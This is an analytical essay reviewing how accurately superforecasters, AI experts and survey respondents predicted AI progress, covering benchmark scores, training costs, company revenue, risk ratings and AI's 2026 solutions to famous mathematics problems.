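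In 2018, OpenAI had reported that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. The teams knew about this trend and had reason to distrust it. One team calculated that, had it continued, the largest experiment in 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. At that pace, the cost would also have exceeded the entire budget of the biggest companies by about 2024. The steepest version of the trend had therefore already failed. Later analyses with more data still showed a doubling roughly every six months, but the superforecasters forecast something close to no growth. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would take 8.4 years to double, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

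A more moderate extrapolation would have done much better. Epoch's model assumed spending would grow by between 34% and 91% a year, well below the average rate since 2009. Starting from $50 million in 2022, even 34% annual growth would bring spending to about $520 million in 2030, three to five times what the XPT groups expected. Ajeya Cotra forecast in 2020 that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. She became less confident in 2022, but by mid-2023 she again thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

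Discussion seems to have made the experts' spending forecasts worse. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who consulted the full tournament report pointed out that the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Another reader suspected groupthink. On long-run threats to humanity, the tournament's main subject, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months.

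### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over the whole set of questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of XPT participants.

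The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, partly because the questions also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Green hydrogen remained far more expensive than they had predicted. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

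In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The two groups of specialists were different, but people may well tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. Expecting faster progress made the AI experts look more accurate and the climate experts less accurate, while the superforecasters' habit of assuming that little will change had the reverse effect. The AI questions alone are therefore not enough to conclude that specialists are better forecasters.

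According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

We can learn little about AI in particular from this result. Applying either rule to MATH in 2021 would have given a score far below Minerva's, while applying a cautious version of the trend rule to training costs would have comfortably beaten both groups. Failure to extrapolate therefore explains the spending forecasts well, but not the first MATH forecast, which missed because of a new combination of methods.

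One hope was that the tournament would show whose opinions about long-run dangers deserve more trust. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, including those for AI. Skill at forecasting the next two years may be unrelated to judgement about the next eighty, but 38 questions, only a handful of them about AI, are a noisy measure of skill and could easily have missed a modest relationship.

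The participants' views about the long run were also hard to interpret. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within the next fifty years (by the end of 2072). Their median probability of annual world economic growth above 15% was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, even though growth that fast by 2070 would also count by 2100.

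The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so if he does, it will count as a miss for both groups.

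## Did forecasts improve after the first surprises?

Some people who made forecasts after 2022 apparently learned from the misses on MATH and MMLU. In a survey that closed in January 2025, the median forecasts for two difficult AI benchmarks were almost exactly right. But the same respondents expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned. A panel of more senior experts, forecasting later in 2025, still expected much slower progress in mathematics and programming than AI systems went on to make.

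### A survey of people who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited the 421 participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the participants as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

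They also expected fast progress. Half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The average forecast in the 2023 ESPAI, which asked about both physical and cognitive tasks, didn't reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2047.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
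|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.

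The FrontierMath forecast depended heavily on timing. Partway through AI Digest's survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later responses raised the overall median to 40%. Hypermind's forecasters were less lucky, because Google announced Minerva on the day their question closed.

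The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain too, because it comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better. Some respondents had predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximum scores for the seven problems, probably because they hadn't looked at the maximums.

Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and others that companies tuned their models to do well on it. A few pointed out that benchmark scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI agrees with all these arguments and is slightly puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%. Only 5% to 10% of the problems seem faulty, and models have together solved 87%.

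People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than other respondents. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Assuming that companies would keep quiet

The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Only a few dozen respondents explained their reasoning, and Epoch AI guesses from their explanations that there were two causes. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also reasoned that companies would prefer not to publish a high score, because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability and attract scrutiny.

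That second error is about institutions, and a person could make it while being entirely right about how fast the technology was improving. In fact, Anthropic published the top score itself, 32 correct answers on the 39 tasks it had managed to set up, according to Planned Obsolescence. By September 2026 companies were advertising high scores on hacking tests, which are alarming but also show customers that a model is good. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and stated that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework.

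Part of the Cybench miss was the organisers' fault. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct starting score of 45% gives 72%, so the outdated figure could explain about half of the 20-point miss.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025. OpenAI then rated its models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of the cybersecurity rating reaching medium, 65% for autonomous behaviour reaching medium, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks reaching high. Epoch AI lists all three as having happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time,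 though three questions is a very small sample.

A model could receive the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a threat of any kind. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the second condition, which was enough on its own. Many respondents had doubted that models would be much help to non-experts. They also argued that models would not come up with truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. Respondents may have expected OpenAI to underreport here too, but that would have lowered their forecasts in every area, so it doesn't explain why their biology forecasts were so much lower.

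The 30% forecast doesn't count as a miss under the 10% rule, and the outcome was not clear-cut. OpenAI replaced its safety framework in April 2025, and AI Digest expected at the time that the change would make the question impossible to settle. By then, however, OpenAI had already written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Other forecasters made the same mistake as AI Digest's respondents. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much help models could give. Better trend extrapolation would not have prevented this, because they were wrong about what existing models could already do.

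### Revenue and public concern

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Few groups were as confident about AI progress as these respondents, so their underestimate counts against the view that people in the AI world exaggerate AI's commercial prospects.

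Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, and two errors of similar size, multiplied together, account for the whole miss. First, the survey materials gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, roughly 1.4 times as much. Second, the median respondent underestimated growth. They expected revenue to grow to about 3.4 times the outdated figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times the more recent one, again a ratio of 1.4.

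Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be much lower. Of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly had the full year in mind, while nine referred to annualised revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, says on Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question. She doubts this made much difference to her answer of about $17 billion, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected.

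Cotra's other errors went the opposite way. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She notes that this pattern is the reverse of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

Respondents greatly overestimated public concern about AI. Gallup, the polling company, asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% mentioned computers or advancing technology. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. A few predicted more than 5%, and some of them expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list. Most respondents probably picked a small round number, but people who think about AI a lot may easily have overestimated how much everyone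 else does.

### What a panel of senior experts expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better guide to established opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

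Each month the panellists receive a new survey, called a wave. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. For most numerical questions they gave a central forecast and a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, and they explained their reasoning in writing. They disagreed a great deal, and differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar answers on average.

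The panel's programming forecasts soon proved too low. Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

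A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. During the survey, four models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so the jump to five is smaller when measured from three instead of one. On such a short test, luck can also change a score by a problem or two. But scores kept rising, and the best was 53% by the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

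The panel was also far too cautious about FrontierMath. In mid-2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems that Epoch AI added to the benchmark in summer 2025.

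These scores aren't strictly comparable with the forecasts, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 123 of the original 300 problems in the main set and the removal of five more. If all of those errors had caused the scoring program to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 57% on the old version, and the experts' forecast of 75% would have been impossible. Some of the errors were probably less serious than that. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The experts still badly underestimated AI systems' mathematical ability, but their error may not have been exactly 19 points.

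Benjamin Todd, who wrote the October 2026 review that reports the 94% score, is a LEAP panellist himself. When he joined in August 2025, he predicted that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. At least six months before he made that forecast, AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. The typical panellist therefore had more information than those respondents but gave a much lower forecast.

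Some panellists may have discounted o3's score of 24% because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and answers. But a simpler explanation is that AI Digest had recruited people who already expected fast progress, so their good benchmark forecasts don't show that AI researchers in general had learned from the forecasting misses of 2022.

Another LEAP question concerned the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this figure. The record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before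 the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts had in effect predicted that the record would double in about seven months, and it doubled in under three weeks. This makes their forecast look worse than it was, because METR's record jumps whenever it tests a better model, and a single jump doesn't show the underlying rate of progress. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its tests contain relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do, so it may be hard to tell whether he was right.

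The other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are also becoming less useful. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra replace RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with harder tests. They include a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which happens to match the 2025 result on the original OSWorld, a different test.

### Which group came closest?

Todd's review compares several groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer. His evidence includes the LEAP questions on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's task lengths, along with questions on company revenue and AI use at work.

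A review like this, done before the deadlines have passed, is bound to find more underestimates than overestimates. If somebody predicts 32% by December 2026 and a model scores 94% in September, the forecast is already too low. But if the best score in September is 20%, it's too early to call the forecast too high, because a better model might appear by December. Four of Todd's five comparisons are with forecasts for the end of 2026, so by October those forecasts could only have been proved too low.

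The fifth comparison, on AI at work, has a different problem, because its starting figure was later revised. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The organisers had told them that the share in late 2024 was 2%, but the researchers who produced that number later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The panellists expected the share to double, but from the revised starting point it grew by only about 40%, so they seem to have overestimated the growth even though their forecast was too low.

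Todd's questions also lean towards subjects where AI has advanced quickly. He says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment so far, but he doesn't discuss the overestimates of public concern and SWE-bench scores. Cotra, one of the best forecasters in the AI Digest survey, was too optimistic about most of its benchmarks.

Many of LEAP's questions about the wider world are still unresolved. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expected 2.2%. If the superforecaster is closer, a review written in 2028 will look less one-sided than Todd's.

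In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The question was nearly settled on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

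The revenue comparison is better supported. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had already passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion at Anthropic, and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports $10 billion at OpenAI. Together, that is an annual rate of $108 billion, so the superforecasters were too low, but by much less than the AI Digest respondents had been a year before.

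Some forecasters learned from their errors. After her poor revenue forecast for 2025, Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $110 billion in revenue by December 2026, with a wide range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies, which now looks too high. Cotra also expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by the end of 2026, which was too low but far closer than the typical LEAP panellist's forecast.

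Todd blames his own low forecasts on two mistakes in extrapolating trends, not on embarrassment. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also thought about benchmark progress in terms of points gained. He now argues that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

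His ranking of the groups is less secure than his main conclusion. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that experts expected slightly more progress where they differed. By Wave 8, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. For example, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030.

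### How far did people change their minds?

The institute has repeated one of its broadest questions, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists answer on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute compared the answers from Wave 1, in mid-2025, with the same people's answers in Wave 8, about nine months later.

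| Average expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters started lower than experts and moved about twice as far. In Wave 1, they most often chose "technology of the decade", alongside credit cards, as the most likely level. By Wave 8, they most often chose "technology of the century", alongside electricity. The share of experts who considered that level the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

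About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one, and 11% went down by more than one. A level is a big step, so the 74% includes many moderate revisions. Small changes can be reasonable. Someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 need not change that view because AI reached a programming score about five years early.

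The panel still expected artificial general intelligence to be decades away. In Wave 8 the organisers defined it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they did, expected the agreement to come in 2050. Superforecasters answered 2047. AI Digest respondents gave a median year of 2030 for machines that could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is at least as hard an achievement.

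The Forecasting Research Institute asked about health, economic growth and life satisfaction in Wave 10 of LEAP, which closed on 7 July 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* does not compare the answers with earlier ones. LEAP's published revisions therefore end before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems solved several famous mathematics problems.

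Those results led at least one prominent commentator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to expect faster progress. Patel had earlier remarked that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but were becoming useful only at the slower pace sceptics predicted. At the start of 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. This is a far bigger revision than the typical LEAP panellist made in the nine months to May. But Patel is one person, and commentators are more likely to announce that they have changed their minds than that they haven't.

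## Why did so few forecasters expect AI to solve famous mathematics problems?

Before 2026, most forecasters thought AI would need about a decade or more to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved two, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters had explained their reasoning in writing, and they had mostly judged AI by how human mathematicians work and how slowly they make progress. Some low forecasts, though, had more to do with the rules of a prize than with AI.

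### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition in which school students try to solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved the same five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said its model followed the contestants' rules, with no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

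In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts had given 8.6%.

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had compared probabilities before the tournament began. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an AI system a less than 8% chance of winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%". Christiano first suggested that anyone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if AI succeeded. If AI failed, Christiano would gain only a factor of 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). He later agreed that people shouldn't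 update so much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. By the same calculation, success would favor Yudkowsky over the XPT superforecasters by a factor of about seven, since they gave 2.3%.

Christiano had raised his estimate after looking up old Olympiad papers, because some years have several easy problems and AI would get four attempts. He gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on a paper. The 2025 paper was roughly like those easier years. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The gold medal therefore depended partly on an easy set of problems, and it did not contradict Christiano's doubts about the hardest ones.

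Some people had been less sceptical. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, though nobody had polled them. A new Manifold market stood at 58% until another commenter bet it down to 40%.

### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers he began posting online in 2002.

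Researchers in the December 2024 round of ESPAI estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) has forecasts from 277 experts on the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. Traders on Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* bet play money, and only 17 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who follows AI closely, made his prediction on the Epoch AI podcast episode *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

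| Who made the forecast | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | 55% by the end of 2029 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Litt | January 2026 | AI will solve none on its own within ten years |
| Metaculus forecasters | mid-2026 | Median of December 2035 |

The LEAP median doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of their forecasts were at 95% or above and the lowest tenth at 10% or below. Superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts', and one superforecaster had even worked through a premortem.

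Forecasters were no more optimistic about individual problems. Litt gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about a year after the LEAP survey. If the chance is the same each year, LEAP's 10% by the end of 2027 implies about 4.5% for the first twelve months. The ESPAI median implies about 4% by September 2026. Both forecasts are misses under the 10% rule if respondents were thinking about when AI would find a proof, which isn't certain for LEAP.

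### From April to November 2026

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* said that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough, although some were as good as discoveries in professional journals. That month, traders on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of a solution before 2027 at 29%.

By July an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on open questions. Mathematicians were also starting to use AI much more, or at least to disclose it more often. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

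OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement in which OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It then set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents took part and had a proof after 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

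Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI started its effort after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

The solution relied on an idea that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) explains that the Clay Institute's version of the equations includes an outside force, which most experts leave out because they assume it makes no difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force alone might be enough to cause a blowup. Some mathematicians consider relying on the force a loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, also found with AI.

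On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than humans had ever written. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

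Alpöge writes that he chose the general approach for this proof, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Litt's prediction was about AI solving a problem autonomously, so the Navier–Stokes solution is a better test of it. OpenAI's agents built on published human ideas for that solution, as mathematicians do, and proved Litt wrong in a little over seven months.

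### Judging AI by the pace of human mathematicians

Many LEAP experts with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate of 0.04 a year stayed constant, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years would be 1 − e^(−0.04*t*).

| By the end of | Chance at the old pace | LEAP experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
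| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost exactly matched what someone would predict if they expected the old pace to continue, with AI helping in every solution. The match could be a coincidence, since experts with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates and the median lies between their forecasts and the low ones. But it shows how little acceleration the panel as a whole expected before 2030.

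A base rate is a sensible starting point, and it would have served forecasters well for most of the previous 25 years. But one solution is very little data to estimate a rate from, and this rate reflects the work of a limited number of human specialists. If all of OpenAI's agents ran throughout, they put in about 100 years of combined running time in under four days.

Progress on old problems isn't steady either. Litt noted on the podcast that mathematicians have often finished a proof fairly soon after the last big idea was found. That fits the Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge's timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November. Litt had also expected a proof to imitate an existing proof of a similar statement about curves, and Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of one such argument. But Litt also gave a reason not to expect a quick solution.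 When André Weil proved the statement about curves in the 1940s, mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis would follow soon, and they waited about eighty years.

### Contest problems and research problems

The Olympiad result persuaded some LEAP experts that AI would keep improving quickly at mathematics, while others thought it was almost irrelevant. A mathematician on the panel argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several forecasters added that AI systems were solving fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

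Litt made a similar argument just after the gold medals. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Among the likely obstacles, he listed long-term planning, consistency and a shortage of training data, but he added that developers might soon overcome some or all of them.

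These forecasters knew that research is far harder than contests, but they wrongly assumed that AI would take many years to progress from one to the other. AI went from the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes in fourteen months and to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen. Todd, who had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, now blames this assumption for part of his error. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. He also hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast.

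It would have been hard to do much better by extrapolation alone, because nobody had a common scale for Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis. In January 2026 Litt suggested watching the length of the software projects that models could manage. He thought the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do any task that takes a human six months, and that if they began to manage software projects of that length, good mathematical research might follow. But by METR's measure the best models were still handling tasks of a few hours that spring, so anyone who waited for six-month projects would not have foreseen AI solving famous problems.

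### Did AI need a new design?

Sceptical LEAP experts also commonly argued that large language models could never do this kind of work. Some wrote that it would take "entirely new architectures", often meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. Others thought that solving a Millennium problem would require deep new concepts, and that pattern-matching models couldn't produce them. More optimistic experts expected ordinary improvements to language models to be enough, especially with human collaborators and proof-checking tools such as Lean.

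The optimists' description is close to what happened. Claude is a large language model, and Alpöge used it with Lean. Howlett describes OpenAI's model as a large language model too, but it is unreleased, so outsiders can't examine its design. If OpenAI has changed something fundamental, the sceptics may have been partly right about one of the two proofs.

A few experts raised a more technical objection. Developers train reasoning models by giving them problems and rewarding correct answers, and it's hard to write problems beyond the level of the best humans. The optimists replied that mathematics is unusually easy to verify. A program like Lean can check whether a proof is valid even if no human could have written it, which removes at least part of the difficulty.

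The claim about new concepts is harder to judge. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have found it very difficult to learn anything from it. The agents may have invented something deep that nobody has yet extracted from the proof, or they may have pushed the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa further than any human had the patience to. In the second case, the sceptics were right that AI couldn't invent new concepts, but they were wrong to think the problem required them.

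### Who believed the companies?

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium problems, and that it would take a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. LEAP experts with high forecasts often treated his statement as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts generally didn't mention it, or dismissed companies' claims about themselves. One of them instead cited Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away" from AI having anything serious to say about any of the problems.

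Hassabis's deadline was July 2026, so he was wrong by about two months, and he was wrong about which company would succeed. DeepMind's approach may also have had little in common with OpenAI's. In January 2026, Litt believed that the DeepMind team was using more traditional methods rather than language models. Even so, a forecaster who gave Hassabis's statement a lot of weight would have done much better than one who ignored it.

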